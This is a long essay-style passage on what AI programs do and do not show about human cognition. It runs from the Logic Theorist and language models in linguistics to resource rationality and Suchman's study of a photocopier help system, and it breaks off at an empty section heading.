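Newell and Simon first ran the program without a computer. Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each acted as one of its subroutines. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compare this with de Prony's organisation of human calculators, a parallel that delighted Simon. Once Shaw had the program working on RAND's machine, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was better than the one in the book. Newell and Simon named the program as co-author of a paper they submitted to the *Journal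 of Symbolic Logic*, but the journal rejected the paper.

The Logic Theorist's 38 proofs showed that a program can find many proofs by following rules for choosing which steps to try. Logicians already knew that a machine could check whether a formula of this kind is a theorem by trying every combination of true and false for its letters. A machine could also, in principle, find every proof by listing all possible proofs in order of length, a method that Newell, Shaw and Simon nicknamed the British Museum algorithm. The program's 14 failures do not undo what the 38 proofs showed, but they limit it to the theorems the program proved. Other programs have since proved far harder theorems.

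Simon wanted more than an existence proof. In 1957 he announced that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words of machines without carefully defining them. Simon and Newell answered that they were using the words exactly as people use them to describe human behaviour. When critics later called the Logic Theorist primitive because other programs found proofs faster, Simon replied that he and Newell had wanted to simulate human problem solving. Since a faster prover is at least as good an existence proof, this defence required a different kind of evidence, about how people search for proofs.

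### From "it behaves like us" to "we work like it"

The step from a program's success to a claim about people is now most common in research that compares artificial neural networks with the brain. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out this step in formal logic. Let P stand for "the model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity" and Q for "the model does what humans do". Researchers often appear to argue:

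- If P, then Q.
- P.
- Therefore Q.

This form of argument is valid, so any fault must lie in the premises. Guest and Martin test "if P, then Q" by considering its contrapositive. If the premise were true, a model that does not do what humans do could not correlate with human data. But image-recognition networks make bizarre mistakes, such as classifying a panda as a gibbon after someone has changed the pixels imperceptibly. Researchers then say that the network needs better training or a different design, not that it never matched human data, so in practice they do not believe the premise.

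Guest and Martin think that the true premise is the reverse, that if a model works as people do (Q), it should match data from people (P). But Q doesn't follow from this premise and P. Logicians call the mistake of inferring it "affirming the consequent". For example, rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it.

To show why the mistake matters, they describe two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one with clockwork inside and the other with a microchip. Both tell the time, but opening the first teaches you nothing about the inside of the second. It would be wrong to infer that the digital clock needs winding because the other one does. They also cite a cautionary demonstration that the activity of neurons in a mouse's brain correlates with the price of a cryptocurrency.

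Their argument does not make matching data worthless. As they acknowledge, inference to the best explanation, which scientists use all the time, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and it works only if the candidates include some good explanations. Probability theory gives a way to say how much a match is worth. The odds that the model works as people do, once we know that it matches, are

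odds(Q, given P) = odds(Q) × Pr(P, if Q) / Pr(P, if not Q)

Any working clock shows the right time, so we can't infer a clock's mechanism from the fact that it does. But a simple pendulum clock runs slow in warm weather because its rod lengthens. If a clock we cannot open runs slow on the same days by the same amount, we have good reason to suspect a pendulum. A match is therefore the strongest evidence of a shared mechanism when a system that worked differently would be unlikely to produce it.

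An existence proof relies only on what the program does and what it contains. A language model can therefore be excellent evidence that a task is possible even if it is poor evidence about how people do it.

### Learning grammar from examples

Linguists have made some of the strongest claims about what learners cannot do. In 1957 Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although presumably neither had ever occurred in English. He concluded that statistics about past sentences could not tell them apart. He later argued that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first "is", would give "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children hardly ever make this mistake,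 although they seldom hear the sentences that would show them the simpler rule is wrong.

Language models refute the 1957 conclusion. Even a simple statistical model that Fernando Pereira trained on newspaper text and described in 2000 gave Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the same words in reverse order. Today's models also refute the broader claim that no learner can acquire English grammar from examples without built-in grammatical rules. They start with random connections and learn to write pages of grammatical English. A network's design does make some patterns easier to learn than others, but the same design also learns computer code and images, so it is not a hidden set of grammatical rules.

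Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend this use of language models against commentaries by linguists, neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers on their 2025 article, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. The article presents the models as proofs of concept for the view that people learn grammar gradually, from use. It also rejects the idea that models make linguistic theory unnecessary, so it claims less than the title of Steven Piantadosi's *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). A model that learns grammar without starting with one can refute the argument that grammar must be innate because it would otherwise be impossible to learn. But children might still be born with a grammar that a different kind of learner doesn't need.

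One of the commentaries, *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), bears on whether the models really do the task. Researchers can measure a model's surprisal at a sentence, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A model that has learned grammar should give "The keys to the cabinet is here" a higher surprisal than the version with "are". By this measure, models trained only to predict text have learned a good deal of grammar. Yet when asked outright whether a sentence is grammatical, they appear unable to judge. They also converse poorly without further training. The existence proof therefore covers telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but not everything that speakers do with their knowledge of grammar.

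*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that the models are useless for linguistics. It objects that they need vast amounts of data and treat language as flat strings of words, whereas children acquire language from very little input, through stages that look nothing like a model's training. Most of these objections are reasons to doubt that models learn as children do, but they don't affect the existence proof. The objection about data is relevant to it, because Chomsky's argument concerns what a child can learn from the language they hear.

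A child who hears 30,000 words a day, a generous estimate, will hear about 110 million in ten years. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model underlying Centaur, on about 15 trillion word-pieces, roughly a hundred thousand times as much, so its success is not evidence about what can be learned from the amount of language a child hears. Smaller models are better evidence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews experiments in which models trained on more realistic amounts of text still learned some of the nested structure of sentences. These experiments weaken the argument from scarce data but don't refute it, because the models learn from text and make more mistakes than adult speakers do.

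The critical commentary also claims that people readily distinguish real languages from impossible ones. For instance, no known human language forms the past tense by placing a marker exactly four words after the verb, although the rule is simple to state. If a model learned such a language as easily as English, it would lack a preference that people have. Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this in 2024 by altering English text in various ways and training small models on each version. The models had more trouble learning the impossible languages than English.

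Some of these languages scrambled word order, which removes information that any learner would use, so the models' difficulty is weak evidence of a human-like preference. A fairer test would compare a counting rule with an equally regular rule based on phrases, the groups of words from which human languages build sentences. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had not made this comparison. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) returns to the question as a programme of research. If a model without a built-in grammar came to prefer phrases to counting, that would refute the claim that this preference has to be innate, but the claim has not yet been refuted.

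### A proof that human-like thinking cannot be learned

A program can show that a task is possible, but only a mathematical proof can show that no program could do it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offered such a proof about learning to behave like a person. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but deny that anyone could build a human-like mind by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

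They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, without errors or bias. She can use any method of machine learning, including methods that nobody has yet invented. She also knows that a program that behaves like people exists. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

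Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that can be written in n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. The fraction is the chance of picking a human behaviour at random. If people might do 5 of 100 possible things, the program has to be right slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations grow more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The method may sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

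The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. This means the time needed to solve it grows impractically fast as n increases, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution. In Perfect-vs-Chance, we are given strings of digits, each labeled 0 or 1, and told that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true.

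Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction. They suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method, which is given the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours" and produces a program. They then test the program on fresh examples, repeat the process several times and keep the best result. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats chance, and if no short program beats chance, nothing the method finds will either. Her method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so she cannot have such a method.

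They conclude that any system engineers build in the near future will be a "decoy", which looks human only until someone tests it rigorously. They extend this to large parts of thinking, such as language and reasoning. Building the parts separately would not help, because if engineers could quickly make and join the parts, they could quickly make the whole.

The argument fails when it replaces human situations and behaviours with strings and labels. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr Ingenia only needed a method that works on human behaviour. The proof assumes one that works on any set of examples a computer can generate quickly, including sets labelled by a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behaviour is far more orderly. A person's chess moves, for example, obey the rules. A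 method could therefore work on human behaviour and fail on the cryptographic labels without contradiction.

Guerzhoy supports this with an existence proof of his own. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on the examples being human, so it would also show that no program can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, into categories. Neural networks have done this since 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and ImageNet's size is fixed. But that reply doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's simpler example of learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn for images of any size, yet their proof would make it intractable too.

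Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. They could argue that people can carry out any procedure, including cryptographic ones, so human behaviour must contain unlearnable parts. But people have small working memories and need pen and paper for long procedures. If the examples include the written steps, learning may become much easier, and if the examples omit them, the task may no longer be a natural one. Any repair would also need a precise definition of "human-like" and would have to allow for learning methods that happen to suit human behaviour, as some network designs suit photographs. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning to behave like a person is feasible, only that nobody has proved it infeasible.

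His objection seems to me decisive against the theorem's main application.

Van Rooij and colleagues also infer that existing systems fail to capture human behaviour even approximately, which doesn't follow either. A theorem about how a problem's difficulty grows with its size cannot show that a particular system fails at a particular size. Centaur, for example, predicts people's choices in experiments better than guessing would. Laboratory choices are simple, however, so this is weak evidence about human behaviour in general.

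### Using computation without building minds

The recommendations in *Reclaiming AI* do not depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues reject what they call makeism, the belief that researchers can build thinking in a machine and that building it is enough to explain it. Some makeists add that nobody can explain thinking without building it. The clocks give a reason to doubt that building is enough, since building a digital clock does not explain a clockwork one. In remarks that Radboud University published, van Rooij and Olivia Guest, Martin's co-author, compared AI models with tide tables, which let people predict the tides long before they knew what caused them.

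Van Rooij and colleagues want to keep the idea that thinking is computation and use it to examine theories. A researcher would first state an ability as an exact problem, with its inputs and outputs, and leave open what procedure and material produce it. Correct answers alone cannot reveal either one. Van Rooij and colleagues still accept simulations as thought experiments about what a proposed mechanism could do, which is close to an existence proof, as long as nobody mistakes the simulation for the mind.

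Computation can also rule out theories of thinking, because people cannot be solving a problem that would take them longer than a lifetime. Suppose a theory holds that, on learning something new, a person chooses the most coherent of all possible combinations of beliefs. With 300 beliefs, each kept or dropped, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Unless people can find the best combination without checking them all, the theory is wrong as it stands. A theorist might then propose that people reconsider only a dozen beliefs at a time, which leaves 4,096 combinations. Unlike the original, the revised theory predicts that people will overlook conflicts between beliefs they do not consider together.

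Guerzhoy's caution applies to this method too. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases people meet, so a theorist who finds a theory intractable may only need to say which cases it covers.

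## Learning about human thinking from machines that work differently

Turing admitted that a machine might fail his imitation game and still be thinking, though very differently from a person. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine plays the game well. This reply applies only to machines that succeed. A machine can solve hard problems without resembling a person at all, and researchers can use the difference to find out what is unique to human thinking.

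Researchers give the same problem to a person and a machine that works differently, then compare how each approaches it. If both approaches share a feature, it probably comes from the problem, since the person and the machine have little else in common. A feature found only in the person's approach is more likely to come from a human limit or habit.

The Princeton psychologist Thomas Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube as an example in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). Twenty moves are enough to solve the cube from any starting position, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that a machine has to look them up in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work towards intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. The cube can be solved without these goals, but people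 need them because they can't memorise the table, only the contents of a short booklet.

This reasoning works only if the machine did not get its method from people. Early problem-solving programs also divided a task into smaller goals, but their designers took the idea from human problem solving, so those programs are not evidence that hard problems require dividing them this way. The same problem applies to language models, because they learn from what people have written.

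### Limited time, computation and communication

Philosophers since Aristotle have asked what makes people unique among animals, and Griffiths extends the question to all intelligent systems, including machines. He answers that human minds have to work with limited time, a fixed amount of computing power and no direct way to copy what they know into another mind.

People have limited time, so they must learn from little data. Even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience, and early humans who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have been killed before seeing that many. Language models learn from far more text than a person could hear in a lifetime. To learn from less, people need strong inductive biases, which are whatever influences a learner's conclusions apart from the data. A newborn gazelle, which can run soon after birth, is an extreme case of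 a learner with strong inductive biases.

A limited lifespan also affects when exploring is most useful. Someone who has just moved to a town gains more from trying an unfamiliar restaurant than someone about to leave, because the newcomer has more chances to go back if it is good. Griffiths suggests that people should explore most when they are young, which may help explain why human childhood is so long.

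Limited computation makes it useful to split a problem into parts, each with its own goal. Go experts have described some moves by computer programs as alien because they could not see what the moves were for. Griffiths thinks the moves may have had no intermediate goal. The programs chose moves that were likely to give a small advantage many turns later, and a player with enough computing power can plan a whole game that way.

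People need language and teaching because their ability to communicate is limited. Engineers can copy what one machine has learned into another, so losing one machine need not matter. When a person dies, everything they learned but did not pass on is lost. Griffiths compares how knowledge builds up over generations to a statistical method called a particle filter. The method keeps a collection of guesses, gives more weight to those that best predicted the latest data, and draws the next collection mostly from them. If each guess is one person's belief, and young people tend to learn from whoever has been most successful, a population can approximate Bayes's rule even though each member holds only one belief.

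All vertebrates share these limits, as Griffiths points out, so they can't explain why people have language and gazelles do not. They are better at explaining why a machine might lack something people have. The account also implies that a machine under the same limits should resemble people in some ways. Griffiths's example is a space probe that has to act alone, with little power and a slow radio link to Earth. The account's main weakness is that it's easy to find a limit that would explain almost any human trait after the fact. A more demanding test is to calculate what a limited thinker should do and then see whether people do it.

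### How much thinking is worth the time

Resource rationality is the view that human thinking makes good use of limited time and computing power. The usual theory of rational choice tells people to take the action with the highest expected value, and ignores the effort of working out which action that is. Griffiths adds this effort by treating the choice of how to think as a decision in its own right. A person should choose the computation c with the highest

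value(c) = max over actions a of E_c[u(a)] − cost(c)

E_c[u(a)] is how good action a looks after the person does computation c, and cost(c) is the time and effort that c takes. Thinking for longer is worthwhile only if it improves the choice by enough to outweigh the extra time and effort.

In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues used this idea to explain a puzzle about human guesses. Psychologists had told people that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked for its total baking time. The median answer was close to the best possible prediction from real baking times, but individual answers varied widely, as if each person had thought of only one or two cakes. Vul and colleagues call each such case a sample, meaning a possibility that comes to mind about as often as it is likely to be true. Statisticians usually take hundreds or thousands of samples, so some critics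 argued that a mind using one or two could not be doing statistical inference.

Suppose a driver has to judge whether the bridge or the tunnel is usually quicker, and each journey that comes to mind points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. If the driver goes by the majority of three journeys, either all three are right or exactly two are, so the chance of a correct answer is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

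With five journeys, accuracy is 83.7 per cent. If each sample takes one unit of time, the number of correct answers per unit of time is the accuracy divided by the sum of the acting time and the number of samples. The table shows this rate multiplied by 1,000.

| Samples | Chance of a correct answer | Correct answers per 1,000 units, if acting takes 10 | Correct answers per 1,000 units, if acting takes 20 |
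|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 63.6 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 60.3 | 34.1 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 55.8 | 33.5 |

One sample is best when acting takes 10 units of time, and three are best when it takes 20. An extra sample adds proportionately less to the total time when each decision takes longer to carry out.

Vul and colleagues analysed a harder kind of question, such as which route will be quicker for the driver today. If the bridge is quicker on 70 per cent of days, a driver who knows this and always takes it will be right only 70 per cent of the time. A driver who goes by a single remembered day will choose the bridge 70 per cent of the time and the tunnel 30 per cent, and will be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Three samples raise this only to 61 per cent, so they are not better than one until acting takes about 34 times as long as drawing one sample. Averaging over every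 degree of uncertainty, Vul and colleagues found that if a mistake loses as much as a correct answer gains, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. If there is no penalty for mistakes and acting takes less than twice as long as sampling, it is best to guess without thinking.

If one lever pays out on 70 per cent of trials and another on the remaining 30 per cent, many people press each lever about as often as it pays. They win about 58 per cent of the time, although pressing the better lever every time would win 70 per cent. A person who relied on one sample per decision would show the same well-known habit. Vul and colleagues predicted that people would use more samples when more money depended on the choice. In 25 earlier experiments, the amount at stake and the estimated number of samples had a correlation of 0.61 (95 per cent confidence interval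 0.28 to 0.81).

This reasonably supports the idea that people adjust how much they think, but the experiments came from different laboratories and may have differed in more than the stakes. Vul and colleagues also had to assume that people were sampling and infer the number of samples from their choices. Saving time is a weaker explanation for the levers than for the traffic, because anyone who notices that one lever pays more can press it every time without further thought.

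A more general objection to resource rationality is that almost any behaviour is the best available if the theorist can choose the costs freely. The theory therefore gains support only when researchers measure the costs separately or, as with the stakes, predict how behaviour will change. The theory also faces a regress, because working out how long to think takes thought too. Defenders answer that the brain needs only a rule that works well on average, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too hasty or think for too long.

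Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that resource rationality can reconcile people's most impressive skills with their apparent irrationality. Gigerenzer often responded to research on human error by arguing that the psychologists had chosen the wrong standard. A proponent of resource rationality can accept both the standard and the error, and add that avoiding the error might have taken more effort than it was worth.

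### What readers forget

Human readers and language models both predict the next word. People read predictable words faster, and researchers measure reading times by tracking readers' eyes or having them press a key to reveal each word. For years, the better a language model predicted text, the better its probabilities matched these reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes how this trend has reversed since about 2022. The newest models predict words so much better than people do that their probabilities match reading times less closely than those of earlier models.

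The early success suggests that much of the difficulty of reading lies in the text, because unlikely words are hard for any system that predicts what comes next. The later failure draws attention to human memory, because large models predict proper names much more easily than readers do. Given the words "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model can supply "Tupelo", but many readers never knew the answer or have forgotten it.

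Short-term memory also affects reading. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", the dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Readers slow down sharply at "ate" because they have lost track of who did what, and language models' probabilities don't account for this slowdown. Readers also stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Models show only mild difficulty with it, perhaps because they can keep several interpretations of a sentence open at once.

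Researchers have tested this explanation by limiting the models' memory. When they gave a model only the last few words, or weakened its access to earlier ones, its probabilities usually matched reading times better. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation because the researchers changed the feature they thought was responsible. Training a model on less text also improves the match, but it changes much more than the model's memory.

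Researchers can also reduce the difference from the human side by letting people keep the text in front of them. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* compares people who saw a tricky statement and a question at the same time with people who saw them one after the other. Those who saw both at once did better than older models such as GPT-4, but the reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 did better still. Forgetting the text therefore can't be the only reason these models beat people at such puzzles.

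### Choosing evidence and weighing it

Lappin (2026) finds in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that fluent language models often handle language differently from humans. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment showing that systems with equal scores can have different strengths.

Each game had four buttons, and pressing one showed either red or green. One button showed red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Players had between 2 and 15 presses, without knowing how many, and then had to name the odd button. In each round the game blocked up to three of the buttons at random. By Bayes's rule, a red multiplies the odds that a button is the odd one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green divides them by five. Each button starts with a 25 per cent chance, so a single green cuts its chance to about 6 per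 cent, while two reds in a row raise it only to 52 per cent.

Forty-six people played 100 games each, and the language models played more than 55,000 in all. People named the right button in about 61 per cent of games, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The researchers measured separately how well players chose which buttons to press and how well they weighed the evidence. They first worked out the best possible guess from the evidence each player had collected. A player who did worse than that guess had weighed the evidence badly. They then compared that guess with the results of a program trained to choose buttons almost perfectly, which showed how much the player had lost by pressing the wrong ones.

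The leading models weighed evidence as well as people did, and sometimes better, but they were worse at choosing which button to press next. The best models came close to the lower three-quarters of the human players, but the top quarter did much better. Luck may explain part of that gap. The top quarter beat the average by about 7 percentage points, but if all 46 players had been equally good, chance alone would have put the top quarter about 6 points ahead over 100 games. A lucky run of lights would also have made their choice of buttons look better than it was. A more telling difference is that the models' presses depended less on what they had already seen than people's did.

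This fits Griffiths's account, in which people have little time to learn and so work hard at choosing what to learn from. The experiment cannot show that limited time produced the skill. Newer models may choose better, but that would not change how far people fell short of the nearly perfect program.

The models became more accurate and more like people when they reasoned for longer before answering. They resembled people more closely than models that researchers had trained on human choices, as Binz and colleagues trained Centaur. This suggests that the models resembled people because both were solving the same problem. There are a limited number of good ways to weigh red and green lights, and a system that gets better at it tends to converge on them.

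The same problems also seem to be hard for people and for reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer. According to MIT News, a team led by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko found in 2025 that the problems needing the most processing from these models were the ones people spent longest on. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, across seven tasks, the length of a model's reasoning had an average correlation of 0.57 with people's response times on the problems within a task. The correlation between the averages for whole tasks was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points.

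Language models may write longer reasoning on problems that take people longer because harder problems need more steps. If so, part of the time people take does not depend on the peculiarities of human brains. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that the written steps are what solve the problems. When they shortened, lengthened or removed a model's written reasoning, its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. They suggest that the model had learned from its training examples to write more about harder problems.

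Hu and Wang found that two models wrote more for the harder kind of sum in 47 of 48 comparisons, so the length of the reasoning follows difficulty quite closely. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people down when the sums were in figures but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. The arithmetic is the same in both formats, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. The model may have learned the pattern from human writing, in which case its agreement with people is not independent evidence about why the sums are hard.

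*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning can lower language models' scores on tasks where deliberation makes people worse. This may mean that deliberation hurts any thinker's performance on those tasks, or only that the models learned their way of deliberating from people.

### Is machine thought alien?

Most of these studies treat the machine as a way to learn about people, but Beatrice Fazi, of the University of Sussex, wants to take machine thought seriously for its own sake. In *Can a machine think (anything new)?*, Fazi (2018) argues that ever since Turing's game, people have judged machines by how well they simulate human thought. By that standard, computation will always seem a poor reduction of thinking, because it leaves out the lived experience, in a particular body, place and time, that human thought grows out of.

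Fazi thinks the usual responses keep the same standard. Some engineers try to make machines more lifelike, and some scientists describe living things as computers. She proposes accepting the gap and treating computation as a mode of thought that is "dramatically alien" to ours. Her main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions a second. In her view, it won by thinking completely differently from him. She suggests that if machines ever think something new, they may do so by following their rules rather than breaking them.

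If likeness to people is no longer the test, we need another reason to call what Deep Blue did thought. Fazi describes machine thought as procedural, instrumental and always quantifying, and as dividing everything into separate steps. That description also fits a pocket calculator and the Turing machine that adds one to a number by following three rules. Fazi says we should keep defining "thought", but her description doesn't distinguish thinking from any other calculation.

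One possible standard, based on Griffiths's approach, is that a system is intelligent if it solves problems, whatever its method. Deep Blue passes, but so does the table of shortest solutions for the Rubik's cube, and few people would call looking up an answer thinking. We could also require the system to handle, in a limited time, cases whose answers nobody has stored. Deep Blue still passes, since no table covers every chess position, but the cube table fails. The standard doesn't require a system to resemble people, so it gives Fazi much of what she wants.

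This standard also makes machine thought less alien than she claims. Under it, Deep Blue counts as thinking because it faced the same problem as Kasparov, though its procedure was alien. Without a shared problem, it would be hard to say why searching through chess positions is thought when the movement of air in a storm is not.

Fazi also argues that machine learning produces programs too complex for their makers to understand, so nobody can judge what the programs learn by how closely it resembles human learning. But brains are hard to understand too, and psychologists still learn much from behaviour. Guiomar and colleagues could tell from the presses and guesses alone that models were closer to people in weighing evidence than in seeking it. Because language models learn from human writing, Fazi's description fits them less well than it fits Deep Blue.

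Her objection to treating every difference as a failure still holds. The language models that fit human reading times worst do so because they predict words too well. That makes them poor imitations of a reader, but it is no reason to deny that their way of predicting words could be thought.

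## What machines' failures showed about human action

When engineers build a machine on a theory of human behaviour, its failures can reveal what is wrong with the theory. Deep Blue's strange way of winning did not count against any theory of how people play chess, because nobody built it as one. The best-known case of a revealing failure comes from Xerox, where researchers in the early 1980s gave a large photocopier a computerised help system and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed people trying to use it. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), she concluded that the designers had misunderstood the role of plans in human action.

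### The planning model

The help system relied on the planning model, which treats action as a kind of problem solving. A person has a goal, works out steps that lead to it, and carries them out, checking progress along the way. The idea is old, but computers gave it an exact form. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute began developing in the mid-1960s, moved objects from room to room under the control of a program called STRIPS. The program described each action by its effects and its preconditions, which must hold before the robot can do it. Shakey could push a box through a doorway into the next room, but it first had to be beside the box, so reaching the box became a smaller goal. STRIPS worked backwards in this way, much as the Logic Theorist did, until it had a chain of actions starting from the robot's present position.

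A second program, PLANEX, monitored the plan's execution. It assumed that the robot had made the move corresponding to each completed step, and it added a small margin of error each time. A camera checked Shakey's position only when the accumulated error grew large enough. Later researchers applied the model to people. NOAH, a program for guiding an apprentice through a repair, gave an instruction and asked whether the apprentice had carried it out. It treated "yes" as proof that the apprentice had understood and succeeded, and "no" as a request for more detail.

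Psychologists turned the same model into a theory of the mind. In 1960 George Miller and his co-authors compared an organism's plans with computer programs and called the two "essentially the same". On this view, people understand one another by recognising the plans behind what others do and say.

Suchman thought this model assumed what it needed to explain. She cites the linguist John Gumperz's example of a secretary who asks a colleague, "Are you going to be here for ten minutes?" The colleague tells her to go ahead and take her break. The colleague has recognised a plan, but the model doesn't explain how. A rule about what secretaries mean by such questions near break time would cover hardly any other conversation, and a general rule that questions can be requests wouldn't be enough to work out that the secretary wants a break. Researchers tried to fill the gap by listing the background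 facts that speakers take for granted. Suchman argued that such a list never ends, because each assumption depends on further assumptions.

### The copier and its users

Richard Fikes, who had created STRIPS with Nils Nilsson, later worked on help for copier users at Xerox. *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System* (Fikes 1983) set out three stages: obtain a description of the task from the user, decide how to do it, and direct the user in carrying it out. The system Suchman studied followed the same pattern. Users answered on-screen questions about their originals and the copies they wanted. The system used their answers to select a plan, then displayed the plan's steps as instructions.

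The machine could detect only a few of the user's actions, such as opening a cover, putting paper in a tray or selecting an option on the screen. The program chose the next instruction by starting from the end of the plan and looking for a requirement that the machine's current state did not meet. This could work well, as when one pair of users found that their original was larger than standard paper and started again with the reduction feature. Because the document cover was already closed, the program skipped the instructions for positioning the document and showed the Start button, as the users expected. But the program had no record of their earlier actions and could not detect whether there was a document on the glass.

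Suchman filmed people who had never used the system, and gave them jobs that she had seen trouble new users in offices. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because people sharing a task have to tell each other what they think is going on. She transcribed the films in four columns. One outer column gave the users' talk and actions that the machine could not register, and the other gave the designers' reasons for the machine's behaviour. The inner two gave the actions that the machine could register and the machine behaviour that the users could see.

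One pair of users wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. They had to open a large unit on the copier, the Bound Document Aid, place a page on the glass, and slide a smaller cover inside the unit over the page. They mistook the whole unit for the cover. The table picks up from that point, using Suchman's four columns.

| What the users did and said | What the machine registered | What the screen showed | The designers' reason |
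|---|---|---|---|
| Read the instruction to slide the document cover, and pushed the whole unit down | The unit closed | How to open the unit | Copying a bound document requires the unit to be open |
| Said "Okay, here we go", began reading, and noticed that "we already did that"; after seven seconds, one asked "Now what do we do?" | Nothing | The same instruction | The unit was still closed |
| Went through the instruction line by line, saying "We did that" | Nothing | The same instruction | The unit was still closed |
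| Selected "Change task description", looking for a way to go on | The selection | The opening questions about the job | Users might want a different job |
| Said that they had already answered these, and selected "Help" | The selection | Help with answering the questions | Users might not understand the questions |

Every display made sense given what the machine had registered, but a person standing beside the copier would have seen the mistake at once. The users also interpreted the screen as they would a human instructor. In conversation, a new instruction implies that the listener got the last one right, and a repeated one means either "do it again" or "that was wrong". People do not normally respond to a mistake by silently going back a step. Another pair made the same error and then read that they should slide the cover firmly to the left. One of them laughed at having "just banged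 it down", but the screen had changed, so they carried on.

Users escaped the loop by trying the step again and looking more closely. One pair reopened the unit, reread the instructions and found the smaller cover. Someone in another pair noticed the word "slide" in the instruction, which did not fit what they had been doing.

Other mistakes went unnoticed for longer. A user who wanted four copies of a three-page document put in only the first page, although the instructions said to load them all. The copier made four copies of that page, which seemed to confirm that she was right, so she replaced it with the second. The screen then displayed an instruction to remove the original. She thought she had just done so and expected the machine to continue, but its program required an empty tray, so nothing further happened.

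### What the films showed about plans

Suchman concluded that human action is situated, meaning that people respond to circumstances and use plans as aids, not as programs. She compared European navigators, who chart a course and try to keep to it, with navigators from Truk, in the Pacific, who start with a destination and steer by the wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. A Trukese navigator can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman thought all action is like the Trukese navigator's, even when people have made a plan. Plans are vague because they have to leave room for the unforeseen, and people afterwards describe what they did as if they had followed the plan.

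The films show that a plan and a few traces of behaviour are often not enough to work out what someone is doing. They do not show that the users acted without plans. One pair got a single copy and complained that they were supposed to have five, so they were comparing the result with their plan. The copier was only halfway through the job, because it needed an unbound master copy before it could make the five.

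A designer could also blame the program rather than the theory. An extra rule that treated a unit closing too early as a likely mistake would have broken the loop. Suchman's better evidence is that the designers did not reliably anticipate the users' questions. One pair began to ask where the Bound Document Aid was just as the screen changed to a picture of it. Another pair wanted to know which part was the document cover, but found an explanation of what the cover was for. Each new rule would help with one mistake, but only if the designers had anticipated it.

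### Vera and Simon's reply

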